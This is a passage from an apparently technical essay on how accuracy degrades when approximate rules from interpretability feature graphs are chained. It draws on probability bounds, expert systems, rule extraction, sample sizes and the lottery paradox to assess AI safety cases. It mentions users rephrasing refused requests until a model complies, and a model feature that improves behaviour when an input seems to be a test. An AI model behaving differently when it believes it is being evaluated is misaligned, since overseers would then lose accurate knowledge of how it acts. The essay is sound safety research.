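The guarantee is weakest when a chain starts from a rare feature and passes through common ones, especially if the common ones appear early. Every rule after the first common feature has many exceptions relative to the number of prompts with A₀. If each feature is twice as common as the one before, each extra rule roughly doubles the total possible error instead of adding one percentage point.

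An accurate rule can lead to a much more common feature but not to a much rarer one, so a chain of rules that has broadened can't narrow down again. If B is active on 99% of the prompts with A, then B must be active on at least 99% as many prompts as A. Over ten rules with 99% accuracy, the base rate can fall by at most about a tenth, but its growth has no such limit.

The guarantee weakens when the middle features are common, but not when the last feature is, because the formula does not include the last feature's base rate. A chain along the path in Claude 3.5 Haiku from particular harms to refusal would lose much of its guarantee because the middle feature, "harmful request", is so broad. That breadth also makes the chain attractive, because it makes the second rule easy to measure.

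### Do exceptions gather where they matter?

These bounds allow for the worst arrangement of exceptions, which may be rare. Johnson and Parikh (2007), in *Probabilistic Conditionals Are Almost Monotonic*, argue that in practice we can usually add conditions to a rule's antecedent safely. "Birds fly" has exceptions, but it would be useless if any further fact about a bird overturned it. We still expect a bird to fly when we learn that it is female, blue, or sitting on the window sill. Learning that it is a penguin changes our minds, but Johnson and Parikh consider such information unusual.

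They support this with a theorem, which assumes that all cases are equally likely, that the sets are large and that the extra condition selects cases at random. In their example, 200,000 cases satisfy the "if" part of a rule and 190,000 of these also satisfy the "then" part, so the rule is 95% accurate. If a fair coin toss decides whether to keep each case, an average of 95,000 cases that obey the rule and 5,000 exceptions remain, with standard deviations of about 218 and 50. Even if the first number is three standard deviations below average and the second is three above, the rule is still 94.8% accurate among the remaining cases. The probability of a higher accuracy than this is more than 99.74%.

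The result doesn't depend on keeping half the cases. Johnson and Parikh say that something similar holds if we roll a die for each case and keep the case only if we roll a six. As the sets grow, the probability of a change in accuracy of any given size goes to zero. They add that someone who accepts a rule that works 95% of the time can hardly reject a form of inference that works 99.74% of the time.

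In the running example, if the 990 prompts with A and B were a random selection from the 100,000 prompts with B, about ten of them would lack C, and almost never more than 20. Another ten prompts with A lack B and may lack C too. The model would refuse about 98% or 99% of requests for the chemical, so the natural guess would be right.

But features don't select prompts at random. In almost all sets of 990 prompts drawn from 100,000, the prompts have nothing in common, and no one would have a word or a feature for them. The theorem is about these sets. Penguins are only one of a vast number of possible sets of birds, but they are a natural group, and what groups them is related to whether they fly. Johnson and Parikh give a similar example with numbers. Of the 25 primes up to 100, 24 are odd, but only one of the two primes below four is. Johnson and Parikh leave open what happens when some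 cases are more likely to be selected than others.

Randomness is defensible as a default assumption. *Probable Probabilities* argues that we can reasonably assume statistical independence when we have no information to the contrary, because such inferences are correct with a probability of 1 on a suitable measure. This is a sensible first guess about an arbitrary pair of rules, but a poor basis for a safety argument about A, since we have information about A. Bamber and Goodman, in *Reasoning with Assertions of High Conditional Probability*, also use probabilities of probabilities to reason from rules with rare exceptions, and hold that the right method depends on the available knowledge.

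Whether exceptions spread out or cluster depends on what causes them. If C's activation is often close to the threshold at which researchers count it as active, trivial differences in wording will determine whether it counts. Its exceptions will then be spread over many topics, and a rare topic will have roughly its share. But if the exceptions have a common cause, they will cluster wherever that cause is present, as they did on Montreal in the rule about Canadian cities. Feature absorption, a known defect of sparse autoencoders, also produces clusters, because a general feature stays inactive on inputs where a more specific one activates in its place.

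The conclusion can fail often even if only a small share of the exceptions to "if B then C" fall on prompts with A. If exceptions are ten times as common on prompts with both A and B as on prompts with B in general, about 99 of the 990 prompts with A and B will lack C. The model would then answer roughly one in ten requests for the chemical. Those 99 prompts would be only about a tenth of the rule's 1,000 exceptions, so no one could detect the problem from the rule's 99% accuracy.

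The worst case doesn't require a bizarre coincidence either. Suppose the model refuses none of the 990 requests. They account for all but ten of the 1,000 exceptions, so the model refuses 99.99% of the other dangerous requests. A single blind spot like this is arguably a more natural explanation of a 1% exception rate than failures scattered evenly over every kind of dangerous request.

There are also reasons to expect exceptions to be concentrated in the topics for which people need a chain. If requests for the chemical are too rare to collect, the training data probably contained few of them too, so the "dangerous request" feature might be active on them but too weak to trigger a refusal. Users also seek out exceptions, because someone who wants the recipe will rephrase a refused request until the model answers. An average over random sets of prompts is no guide to prompts found this way.

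## What must be measured for a chain to hold?

A rule's accuracy on dangerous requests in general doesn't determine the refusal rate for one rare chemical, because the rule's exceptions may be concentrated in requests about that chemical. To draw a conclusion about that rate, a researcher has to measure the rules on different inputs, such as requests about that chemical, defend an assumption about where the exceptions fall, or find rules that have no exceptions.

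### Measuring rules where the earlier features are active

The most direct repair is to measure "if B then C" only on prompts where A is active too. In the running example, A is active on 1,000 prompts, and B on 990 of those. If the model refuses 99% of these 990, it refuses at least 980 of the 1,000 requests for the chemical, whatever it does with the other ten. In general,

P(C|A) ≥ P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

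Pfeifer's *Reasoning about uncertain conditionals* gives both limits for the matching inference, from "B" and "if B then C" to "C". If the premises have probabilities x and y, the conclusion has a probability between xy and xy + 1 − x. Here both premises have a probability of 99%, so the refusal rate, which before could be anything, lies between 98.01% and 99.01%.

In a longer chain, each rule's accuracy has to be measured on inputs where all the earlier features are active. The accuracies can then be multiplied, so a chain of ten rules with 99.9% accuracy is at least 99.0% accurate. This doesn't assume independence, because each accuracy already takes the earlier features into account. The base rates of the middle features also no longer matter. With accuracies measured this way, a chain of four 99% rules from a rare feature through common ones is at least 96% accurate, whereas otherwise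 it has no guarantee in the worst case.

Data miners know this repair well. *Redundancy, Deduction Schemes, and Minimum-Size Bases for Association Rules* (Balcázar, 2010) notes that when the rules "if A then B" and "if A and B then C" each have an accuracy of at least γ, "if A then C" has an accuracy of at least γ².

This repair saves no data, because it requires the scarce prompts with A, and a researcher who has those can count how often C is active on them without using the chain. The repair is still useful when the safety claim is about the middle steps, or when one of the rules is true by definition and only the others need testing.

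### Screening off

A researcher who has no prompts where A is active must instead make an assumption, usually that B screens off A from C. This means that once we know B is active, learning that A is active does not change the probability of C. P(C|A and B) then equals P(C|B), which the researcher has already measured on plentiful inputs, so P(C|A) is at least the product of the two accuracies, or 98.01% in the running example. The guarantee also holds if A makes C more likely given B, so the researcher only needs to assume that A does not make C less likely when B is active. In a longer chain, each feature must screen off all the earlier ones together from the next.

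This assumption holds for the complete activations of a layer, across all tokens. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer below, so once one layer's activations are known, earlier layers add no information about later ones. The assumption can fail for B, which is a single feature reduced to "active" or "inactive". Information about A can still reach C through other features, through activity that no dictionary captures, or through the strength of B, which may be barely active on requests for an obscure chemical. The rule about Canadian cities failed on Montreal in this way.

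A researcher can look for such side paths by holding B's activation fixed, switching A on and off, and watching C. If C changes, screening off is doubtful. If C doesn't change, another property of the prompts with A, such as an unusual language, could still affect it, and the experiment may have put the network into a state that no real prompt produces.

Exact screening off probably won't hold, but a weaker assumption is often enough. Suppose that exceptions to "if B then C" are at most k times as common on prompts with both A and B as on prompts with B in general. Then C is inactive on at most a fraction ε₁ + kε₂ of the prompts with A, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the two rules' exception rates. Screening off is the case where k is 1. With no assumption, k in the running example can be as high as 101, the number of prompts with B divided by the number with both A and B. If k is 5, the model refuses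 at least 94% of requests for the chemical.

To choose k, a researcher could measure the exception rate separately for many chemicals that are common enough to sample. If the worst of 200 has four times the average rate, a k of 5 is a reasonable guess for the next one, but only a guess, because rarity itself may affect the exception rate. Testing even a handful of prompts with A helps a lot. If the model refused thirty out of thirty independent requests for the chemical, an exception rate above 10% would be implausible.

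### What expert systems taught

The builders of rule-based expert systems faced the same choice in the 1970s. MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing bacterial infections, had several hundred rules, each with a certainty factor from −1 to 1 that an expert supplied. It multiplied certainties along a chain of rules, so if it had inferred B with a certainty of 0.8 and the rule from B to C had a factor of 0.9, it assigned C a certainty of 0.72. If two rules each supported the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.8, it assigned that conclusion 0.96.

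This was convenient because the program could apply each rule without considering how it had reached B or what other information it had. In the 1980s David Heckerman showed that certainty factors agree with probability theory only under strong independence assumptions. For example, separate pieces of evidence must be independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Eric Horvitz and Heckerman also objected that people used the factors inconsistently, sometimes as a degree of belief and sometimes as a change in belief. Judea Pearl criticised rule-based systems more generally for applying a rule whenever its "if" part held, regardless of everything else. If two rules both respond to the word "bomb", a program that combines their factors of 0.8 and 0.8 into 0.96 counts essentially the same evidence twice.

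Bayesian networks, which Pearl did much to develop, make independence assumptions explicit. They are diagrams with arrows to each feature from its "parents" and a table of the feature's probability for every combination of parents. Given its parents, a feature is assumed to be independent of everything that isn't downstream of it. If the only route from A to C goes through B, the missing arrow from A to C represents the assumption that B screens off A from C, which a critic can test. But the tables can become large. A feature with ten parents, each active or inactive, needs 1,024 probabilities, and many of those combinations may never occur in the data. A rule graph looks much like a Bayesian network, but a missing link in it normally means only that a measured accuracy or similarity was low. This isn't an independence assumption, so it doesn't justify multiplying along the graph's links.

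### Rules without exceptions

Exceptionless rules chain without loss. A chain can also mix them with approximate rules, and then their position matters.

When "if B then C" has no exceptions and "if A then B" is 99% accurate, "if A then C" is at least 99% accurate, because C is active wherever B is. If instead "if A then B" is the rule without exceptions and "if B then C" is 99% accurate, there is no guarantee when A is rare, because the exceptions to "if B then C" can include every prompt with A. The running example falls into this second case if it relies on the exceptionless rule that is easiest to obtain, which goes from the rare chemical to dangerous requests.

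Evidence that a rule has no exceptions has to come from a definition, from a proof about the network's weights, or from checking every possible input, which is feasible only when there are few inputs. A sample with no exceptions is not enough, because there may be exceptions among the inputs that were not sampled.

### Rules that all meet one threshold

A researcher may have a list of rules that all meet some accuracy threshold, say 90%, and want to know which other rules must meet it too. Atserias, Balcázar and Piceno (2019) solved this problem completely in *Relative Entailment Among Probabilistic Implications*, for rules that can have several features on either side. A set of premises entails a conclusion at threshold γ if the conclusion has an accuracy of at least γ in every dataset where all the premises do. This standard permits no loss of accuracy, so even the repaired chain fails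 it, because the chain guarantees only γ², which is smaller than γ.

Atserias and colleagues use records of the 2,201 people on board the Titanic to show a simple way one rule can entail another. At a threshold of 54%, one rule that holds in the data is "if someone travelled third class, they were an adult man and died". This entails "if someone travelled third class and was male, they died". With "male" moved into the "if" part, the rule covers fewer people but still includes everyone who fit the original rule, so its accuracy can't fall.

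It is more surprising that two rules can jointly entail something that neither entails alone. At a threshold of 70%, the data contain these two rules:

- If someone was in the crew, they were an adult and died.
- If someone was in the crew, they were male and died.

Together the two premises entail "if someone was an adult man in the crew, he died", also at 70%. Each premise fails for at most 30% of the crew, so crew members break at most 0.6 premises on average. Anyone who isn't an adult man breaks at least one, so leaving these people out can't raise the average. The adult men who remain break both premises if they survived and neither if they died. Their average is therefore twice the fraction who survived, so at most 30% of them survived.

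The argument works for any threshold of at least 50%. Below that, people could break more than one premise on average, and leaving out those who break just one could then raise the average.

Atserias and colleagues proved that thresholds matter in this way for any number of premises. If γ is below 1/k, then k rules never jointly entail anything, apart from what one of them entails alone or what is trivially true because the conclusion only repeats its own "if" part. If γ is at least (k − 1)/k, joint entailment occurs in exactly characterised cases. For ten rules, the two limits are 10% and 90%. Some subset of the premises must meet these conditions:

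- Any input that breaks none of these premises either has the "if" parts of all of them or of none.
- The "if" part of the conclusion contains the "if" parts of all these premises, and every feature in it appears somewhere in them.
- The "then" part of each premise, together with the "if" part of the conclusion, contains everything in the "then" part of the conclusion.

Each set of premises has its own critical threshold between the two limits, at which the inference starts to hold. Atserias and colleagues give an example with three rules where this threshold is about 57%.

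The condition on "if" parts rules out ordinary chains. Deriving "if A then C" from "if A then B" and "if B then C" would require the "if" part of the conclusion to contain B, but it contains only A. This is true for any threshold below 100%. A researcher who keeps only rules above 99.9% can therefore derive new rules that meet the same standard, but never by following a path through the graph. The rules that can be derived also seem to be rare in practice, since Atserias and colleagues consider cases like the Titanic one extremely uncommon in real data.

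They extended their results to data that also contain exceptionless rules, which can replace approximate premises. In the records, everyone in the Titanic's crew was an adult. Given this, the single premise "if someone was in the crew, they were male and died" entails the conclusion about adult men. They recommend handling exceptionless rules separately, since chaining them adds no error.

### How many samples?

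All these repairs depend on measured accuracies, and high accuracies take many samples to establish. If a rule's true exception rate is ε, the probability that N independent inputs all obey it is (1 − ε)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−εN), which falls to 5% when εN is about 3. So a researcher who tests N inputs and finds no exceptions can be 95% confident that the exception rate is below about 3/N.

To be 95% confident in ten rules together, a researcher can allow each rule a 0.5% chance of a misleading result, which keeps the chance of at least one misleading result to at most 5%. Then εN must be about 5.3, instead of 3 for a single rule, so showing an exception rate of at most 0.1% requires about 5,300 samples per rule with no exceptions.

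| What the researcher wants to establish with 95% confidence | Samples without any exception |
|---|---|
| One rule has at most 1% exceptions | 300 |
| One rule has at most 0.1% exceptions | 3,000 |
| Ten rules all have at most 0.1% exceptions | 5,300 per rule |
| Every clean rule among six billion candidates has at most 0.1% exceptions | 25,500 per rule |

The last row is about the size of the graph that Balcells and colleagues built. Someone who searches it for rules with no observed exceptions will find some that passed by luck. A rule with 0.2% exceptions passes a test on 5,300 inputs only about once in 40,000 attempts, but six billion candidates allow many attempts. The required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Choosing ten rules first and then testing them on 5,300 new inputs requires even fewer test inputs.

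To measure each rule where the earlier features are active, the researcher needs 5,300 inputs on which the first feature, A, is active. In the running example, A is active on one prompt in 1,000, so finding them would take 5.3 million ordinary prompts. For a feature that is active on one token in a million, it would take 5.3 billion tokens. Balcells and colleagues used 10 million tokens, which would contain about ten examples of such a feature.

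The samples must also be independent and resemble the inputs that the safety argument covers. Fifty prompts with a hundred paraphrases each are closer to 50 samples than to 5,000. Prompts written by a language model may all share that model's patterns, in which case the result applies only to similar prompts.

To pass the test reliably, a rule must be much better than the target. A rule with a true exception rate of 0.05% meets the 0.1% standard, but it would show at least one exception in 5,300 inputs, and so fail, about 93% of the time. A rule needs an exception rate of around one in 50,000 to have a 90% chance of passing. The researcher can design the test to allow one exception, but this raises the number of samples required from 5,300 to about 7,400.

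By these figures, chaining rules seems less efficient than testing the last feature directly when inputs with A are available. Ten rules with at most 0.1% exceptions each guarantee that the last feature is active on about 99% of inputs with A. But the same 5,300 inputs can be used to test all ten rules, and if no rule failed on any of them, the last feature was active on every one. That result directly bounds the last feature's failure rate at about 0.06%. For a bound of 1%, 300 inputs would have been enough.

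If B screens off A from C, the chain needs fewer inputs with A, because only the first rule requires them. The 5,300 samples for "if B then C" can be any dangerous requests. The saving in inputs depends entirely on the screening-off assumption, so the argument is no stronger than the case for that assumption.

### One guarantee for a whole set of rules

A researcher can test the whole set of rules together, rather than certifying them one at a time, by measuring the share of inputs on which at least one rule fails. Suppose this share is at most ε. On all other inputs every rule holds, so everything that follows from the rules holds too. A derived rule "if A then C" therefore fails on at most a share ε of inputs, however many steps the derivation took.

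As with the material conditional, a claim about inputs with A requires dividing this share by A's base rate:

P(not C|A) ≤ ε/P(A).

In the running example, A is active on 0.1% of prompts. To guarantee that the model refuses at least 95% of requests for the chemical, ε must be at most 0.005%, or one prompt in 20,000. By the 3/N rule, showing this takes about 60,000 ordinary prompts on which no rule fails.

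That takes at least as much data as testing the conclusion directly. A sample of 60,000 prompts contains about 60 with A, and if the model refused all 60, that would support the same 95%. The joint guarantee is useful because one sample covers every conclusion derivable from the rules, including conclusions nobody had in mind when collecting it. It also accounts for overlap between the rules' failures. Its weakness is that adding rules can raise ε but never lower it, so in a very large set, at least one rule may fail on almost every input.

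Some learning methods guarantee an approximate equivalence instead of an if-then rule, as *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026) explains for a system called Robust Logic. An error is then any input where A is active without B, or B without A. If at most a fraction ε of inputs are errors, the base rates of A and B can differ by at most ε. A chain of equivalences therefore can't lead from a rare feature to a much more common one unless ε is large compared with the rare feature's base rate.

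### Extracting rules by asking the network

Ana Ozaki and several co-authors have extracted whole rule sets with guarantees of this kind. They use Horn rules, which have any number of features in the "if" part and at most one in the "then" part. An empty "then" part means that the combination of features in the "if" part is impossible. Horn rules suit chaining because programs can quickly work out what follows from a set of them.

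The method comes from the theory of learning from queries, with the trained network as the teacher. In a membership query, the learning algorithm presents one input and the network classifies it. In an equivalence query, the algorithm proposes a full set of rules and receives either a confirmation or a counterexample. For a target of m Horn rules over n variables, *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries* (2018) cites an algorithm that needs on the order of mn equivalence queries and m²n membership queries. According to *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026), without queries, no efficient method can learn such rules from random examples and express them in Horn form unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most theorists believe they are not.

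Running a network shows how it classifies one input, but not whether a set of rules matches it on every input. Researchers therefore replace each equivalence query, which would check for a complete match, with a batch of random inputs. Any input that the rules and the network classify differently is a counterexample. If they agree on the whole batch, they probably disagree on only a small share of all inputs, and the larger the batch, the smaller that share is likely to be.

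In *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks with Partial Interpretations*, Persia and Ozaki (2022) converted records of 165 liver cancer patients into 204 yes-or-no variables and derived a set of rules from them. They trained a small network to recognise whether an input obeyed those rules, then extracted rules from the network. With a limit of 100 equivalence queries, the extraction took about 60 hours. The extracted rules disagreed with the network on 5.8% of randomly generated inputs and with the original rules on 9.2%.

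Since the extracted set and the network disagree on 5.8% of inputs, at most 5.8% of inputs can break a rule that follows from the set while the network accepts them. But if the "if" part of the rule holds on 5.8% of accepted inputs or fewer, the rule could fail on all of them and still meet this bound. Many of the extracted rules had around 40 variables in their "if" parts. If each variable had the required value half the time, all 40 would have it about once in a trillion random inputs. For such rules, high overall agreement is no evidence that they are accurate where they apply. Persia and Ozaki also found that when the batches were too small, the algorithm stopped with few rules or none, because random inputs rarely exposed a mistake.

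The standard formula for the batch size covers all possible sets of Horn rules at once. With 204 variables, it requires on the order of 2²⁰⁴ inputs, so Persia and Ozaki used much smaller batches. Drawing a new batch for each proposal avoids this requirement. The algorithm then fixes each proposal before the inputs that test it are drawn, so the batch size depends on the number of proposals rather than the number of possible rule sets. For 100 proposals, 95% confidence and an ε of 1%, about 760 inputs per batch are enough.

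*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) uses a different formula, which tolerates a few disagreements between the tree and the classifier in the sample. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, and the formula guarantees the fidelity of the tree as a whole. With a million candidate trees and one permitted disagreement, about 1,850 samples give 95% confidence in a fidelity of at least 99%.

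The classic algorithm may never stop if a network doesn't behave exactly like a set of Horn rules, and real networks rarely do. *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) adapts the algorithm to find the "Horn envelope", which consists of all the Horn rules that the network obeys, in their most compact form. If the queries were answered perfectly, these rules would have no exceptions and would chain without loss, but sampling removes that certainty. The adapted algorithm is fast only when the network behaves almost like a set of Horn rules, and its running time grows exponentially in the worst case.

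Rule extraction has been tested on four language models from the BERT and RoBERTa families, which fill in blanks in a text. Each input gave a person's period of birth, continent, occupation and gender, and the model had to supply "he" or "she". With 200 equivalence queries, a run took 12 to 16 hours, and five rules appeared in all ten runs for every model. According to these rules, nurses are never men, and priests, mathematicians, footballers and bankers are never women. The short "if" parts of these rules hold on a fair share of the inputs, so dividing the overall error by their base rates increases it much less than it does with 40 variables. The recurrence of the rules across runs shows that the search is stable, but finding each rule's exception rate would still require counting exceptions on the inputs it covers, such as those about nurses or bankers.

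The larger obstacle for a safety argument about a network's inner steps is that these rules only link inputs to outputs. Ozaki warns in *Actively Learning from Machine Learning Models with Queries and Counterexamples* that an explanation extracted from a black-box model does not explain the model's internal behaviour. One could include internal features among the variables, but the algorithm has to query arbitrary combinations of them, and an experimenter can't simply write a prompt that makes three chosen features active and a fourth inactive. Setting the activations directly would answer the query, but perhaps for a state the network never reaches by itself.

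## Can every rule be accepted when the full set almost surely contains a mistake?

After good testing, a researcher can be almost certain that each rule in a graph is as accurate as reported, and just as certain that at least one of them is not. A rule can have exceptions and still be as accurate as reported. People rarely carry doubts about reported accuracy through every later step. Once their doubt about a statement is small enough, they accept it, meaning they use it as a premise and stop attaching a probability to it.

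The philosopher Henry Kyburg defended this practice. In *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Kyburg (2013) points out that engineers take the strength of a material as given, and scientists take it as given that a measurement's error is within some limit. The higher the stakes, the more probable a claim must be before it is accepted. If nobody will face odds longer than ten to one, a probability above 90% leads to the same actions as certainty.

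### The lottery and the preface

Kyburg also found the best-known difficulty with thresholds, which he presented in 1959 and published in 1961. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize, ticket 1 has a 99.9999% probability of losing. If high probability is ever enough for acceptance, we should accept that ticket 1 will lose, and likewise for every other ticket. Together these statements imply that no ticket will win, yet we also accept that one will. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a larger lottery creates the same problem.

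Three principles that each look reasonable conflict here:

- Accept any statement that is probable enough.
- If you accept two statements, accept their conjunction, which is the statement that both are true.
- Never accept a contradiction.

David Makinson published the preface paradox in 1965, without knowing of Kyburg's work. He got the idea from a mathematics textbook whose author acknowledged in the preface that errors must remain. The author has checked each statement in the book and believes it, but also believes that at least one of them is false. These beliefs can't all be true, yet it seems reasonable for the author to hold them all.

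Kyburg concluded that we must reject the conjunction principle, while Makinson concluded that it can be rational to hold beliefs one knows are inconsistent. Makinson (2012), in the later paper *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, regards the two conclusions as complementary.

The terms of the lottery guarantee that one of the statements "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on is false, whereas the book's author has only experience as a reason to expect an error. The lottery statements also depend on each other, since ticket 2 becomes slightly more likely to win if ticket 1 loses. John Pollock blamed the lottery paradox on this dependence and treated the preface as a separate problem. Kyburg (2013) replies in *Probabilistic Acceptance* that many state lotteries have independent tickets and still produce the paradox.

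A rule graph is more like the book than the lottery. It could be free of mistakes, though that is very unlikely, and further testing can find the mistakes it has, whereas no amount of checking can identify the winning ticket before the draw.

### How many statements does a contradiction take?

If several statements can't all be true, at least one is always false, so the average number of false statements is at least one. That average equals the sum of the statements' uncertainties, which must therefore be at least 1. If a statement is accepted only when its uncertainty is at most 1%, it takes at least 100 accepted statements to produce a contradiction. A lottery with 100 tickets reaches this limit exactly. Kyburg proves the general version, in which a threshold of 1 − ε requires at least 1/ε statements, without assuming independence.

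The preface paradox usually needs more statements, because "at least one of these is false" has to pass the threshold too. If errors are independent and each statement is 99% probable, a book needs 459 statements before its author can be 99% sure it contains an error. If both figures are 99.9%, it needs 6,905.

Staying below the limit rules out a contradiction, but it doesn't make a conclusion probable, since the premises' uncertainties still add up.

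### A graph of 10,000 rules

Suppose a graph contains 10,000 rules and each is 99.9% likely to be correctly stated, meaning that its true accuracy is at least the reported one. On average, ten rules are wrong. If the errors are independent, between four and 16 rules will be wrong about 96% of the time, and the chance that none is wrong is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.005%. An assessor who accepts any claim that is at least 99.9% likely to be true would then accept every rule and also accept that at least one is wrong.

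The 0.005% chance of a flawless graph assumes that errors in the rules are independent, while the average of ten wrong rules holds either way. At the other extreme, the only possible error might be a bug in the testing software that has a 0.1% chance of occurring and would make every rule wrong at once. The average number of wrong rules would still be ten, but the graph would have a 99.9% chance of being flawless.

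A graph that almost surely contains mistakes can still support particular claims. If each rule carries 0.1% doubt, the doubts for a claim that rests on five named rules add up to at most 0.5%, and mistakes among the other 9,995 rules don't affect it. The five rules' exceptions add to this doubt. The limit rises to 5% for a claim that rests on 50 rules, and at 1,000 rules it reaches 100%, which guarantees nothing.

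The assessor can also claim that at least 9,900 of the rules in the whole graph are correct. By the counting that Adams and Levine applied to their survey of Democrats, this claim has an uncertainty of at most about 10%, no matter how the errors depend on each other. One answer to the preface paradox is that someone who writes a long book asserts only something similar, that the vast majority of its statements are true. That is a sensible way to read a book, but it helps little with a chain, because a chain depends on its particular rules being correct.

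### Why "no path" claims are hardest

Suppose a safety argument claims that no path leads from X, a feature for "this is only a test", to Y, a feature for better behaviour. A rule included in the graph by mistake can't undermine this claim, because removing it would only remove paths. The claim could be false, though, if the graph is missing a rule that would complete such a path.

Suppose the graph has 2,000 features and X leads to 100 of them, including X itself but not Y. The claim holds if none of these 100 features really links to any of the other 1,900, which requires 190,000 links to be truly absent. If each were 99.9% likely to be absent, we would expect the graph to be missing 190 real links. To keep the sum of the doubts below 5%, the average doubt about each link's absence must be below one in 3.8 million.

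Many omissions would be harmless because they lead to features from which Y can't be reached. If the graph shows 50 features leading to Y, counting Y itself, only 100 × 50 = 5,000 of the absent links would each complete a path on their own. Any other hidden path needs at least two omissions. Such omissions would rarely occur together if they were independent, but they may well have a common cause. If the researchers' dictionary has no entry for some feature Z, the links from X to Z and from Z to Y are both missing, and Z isn't among the 2,000 features counted.

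Even a graph that includes every rule meeting its accuracy cutoff leaves out weaker links. If researchers list only rules that are at least 90% accurate, Y could be active on 80% of the inputs where X is active, and the graph would show no link between them.

### Chains picked for their scores

The limit of 0.5% doubt applies to five rules chosen without looking at their scores. In practice, a researcher is likely to search the graph's many chains for a convincing one. If each of the 2,000 features has five outgoing rules, up to 3,125 chains of five rules start from any one feature, and up to 6.25 million from all of them. The number of combinations grows quickly in the birthday problem too, which *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) discusses. Two people have a 1/365 chance of sharing a birthday, but 23 people form 253 pairs, and a match among them is more likely than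 not.

Selecting the rules with the best test results favours those that were lucky. If a researcher tests 1,000 rules on 100 inputs each, and every rule is really 95% accurate, about six will show no exceptions. A chain of five such rules looks perfect, but it guarantees only about 77% accuracy, even if each rule is still 95% accurate on inputs where all the earlier features are active.

The selection also changes the probability that a rule is incorrectly stated. Of the 10,000 rules in the graph, ten are wrong on average. Suppose exactly ten are wrong, and that they were accepted because something inflated their scores, such as near-duplicates among the test inputs. All ten might then be among the 100 highest-scoring rules. In that case, a rule from this group has a 10% chance of being wrong, instead of 0.1%. Five rules drawn at random from the group include at least one wrong rule 42%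 of the time, compared with 0.5% for five drawn from the whole graph.

No correction is needed if the 99.9% figure already accounts for each rule's own score and the ways scores go wrong. But such a figure is more likely to be an average for a whole method, and an average is a poor guide to the extremes. Testing the chosen chain on new inputs removes the effect of luck, but not errors such as a wrong label. A researcher who reports only the chosen chain should also report how many others were considered, because readers can't otherwise judge how much of its score to discount.

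### Which principle should give way?

Kyburg keeps the probability threshold for accepting a claim but drops the rule that accepting several claims separately commits us to accepting their conjunction. If asked whether ticket 7 will win, he would answer "no". If asked whether tickets 7 and 8 will both lose, he might say that he doesn't know and give the probability. On this view, an argument with several premises obliges us to accept its conclusion only if the premises are probable enough taken together. In the rule graph, an assessor can accept each rule at a level of 99.9%, and whatever follows from five of them at 99.5%.

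The best objection is that this loses much of the benefit of accepting rules. Acceptance was meant to spare the assessor from tracking probabilities, but now the assessor has to track how many premises lie behind every conclusion. If a team files a five-rule conclusion as "accepted", a colleague may combine it with four similar ones and rest a claim on 25 rules without noticing. One can prevent this by attaching to each conclusion a list of the assumptions behind it, as a reasoning system by Johan de Kleer did in the 1980s, but that takes more book-keeping than most written safety arguments contain.

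Makinson would keep conjunction as a "lossy" rule, like image compression, which is harmless if the original is sharp and isn't compressed too often. He would tolerate a known inconsistency if it takes many statements to produce and would be difficult to remove. Removing it from the rule graph would be very difficult. Being 95% sure that no rule is wrong would mean keeping only 51 of the 10,000 rules, assuming independent errors. Keeping all of them and guaranteeing the same 95% would mean reducing the doubt about each rule from one in 1,000 to one in 200,000. Makinson recommends rechecking for as long as the effort is bearable.

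Others keep conjunction and consistency and restrict what we may accept. One could accept probable statements one at a time, as long as each is consistent with those already accepted, but Kyburg notes that the result depends on the order. In the lottery, we would have to accept that whichever ticket we considered last will win. An assessor who began with "at least one rule in this graph is wrong" could accept 9,999 rules and would then have to declare the last one false. Keith Lehrer proposed accepting a statement only if it is more probable than every competing one. Kyburg objects that if the tickets have slightly unequal chances, this lets us rule them out one by one, starting with the least likely, until we accept that the likeliest ticket will win, however small its chance. Douven and Williamson (2006), in *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox*, argue that a broad class of formal repairs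 amounts to requiring a probability of 1. No rule that rests on a sample would meet that standard.

In the simplest form of Hannes Leitgeb's more recent stability theory, an assessor accepts one strongest statement and everything that follows from it. This statement must remain more probable than not given any new evidence compatible with it. "Ticket 1 will lose" fails this test because its probability would drop to 50% if we learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2. The theory therefore avoids the paradox by letting us accept nothing about individual tickets.

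However, what we may accept depends on how finely we divide up the possibilities. If the only question is whether ticket 1 wins, we can accept "ticket 1 will lose", although the evidence for it is still purely statistical. Similarly, an assessor who considers just five rules can accept that all five are correct, but one who considers every combination of right and wrong among 10,000 rules, with independent errors, can accept only that at least one rule is correct. The second assessor cannot accept even that at most 30 rules are wrong, which is almost certain. They might learn that either 30 particular rules are the only wrong ones or more than 30 are wrong, and the second would then be overwhelmingly more likely. Leitgeb treats this as a legitimate dependence on context. In a safety case, though, the people who make the argument also choose the context, and they could make a rule acceptable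 by leaving other rules out of the discussion.

Richard Jeffrey preferred to do without acceptance, which he contrasts with partial belief in *Dracula Meets Wolfman* (1970). On this view there is no paradox, because the 99.9% probability that each rule is right is consistent with the very low probability that the whole graph is right.

Kyburg concedes that one could in principle represent all knowledge this way, but answers that science and engineering don't work like that. It is also impractical, because the 10,000 separate probabilities don't determine how likely any combination of errors is, as the software bug example shows, and there are 2 to the power of 10,000 combinations. Kyburg adds that probabilities themselves usually rest on statistics that somebody has accepted. Someone who is only 99% sure that a coin is close to fair shouldn't bet at a thousand to one that it won't land heads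 twelve times in a row. By the same reasoning, a one-in-a-million risk estimate in a safety case isn't credible if it depends on a model of errors that we are only 99% sure is right.

For a chain of five rules named in advance, the choice between these answers makes little practical difference. Kyburg, Jeffrey and, if only those rules are considered, Leitgeb would all let an assessor rely on all five, with a joint probability of about 99.5%. They disagree about claims that depend on thousands of rules.

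### Inferences that survive a fixed threshold

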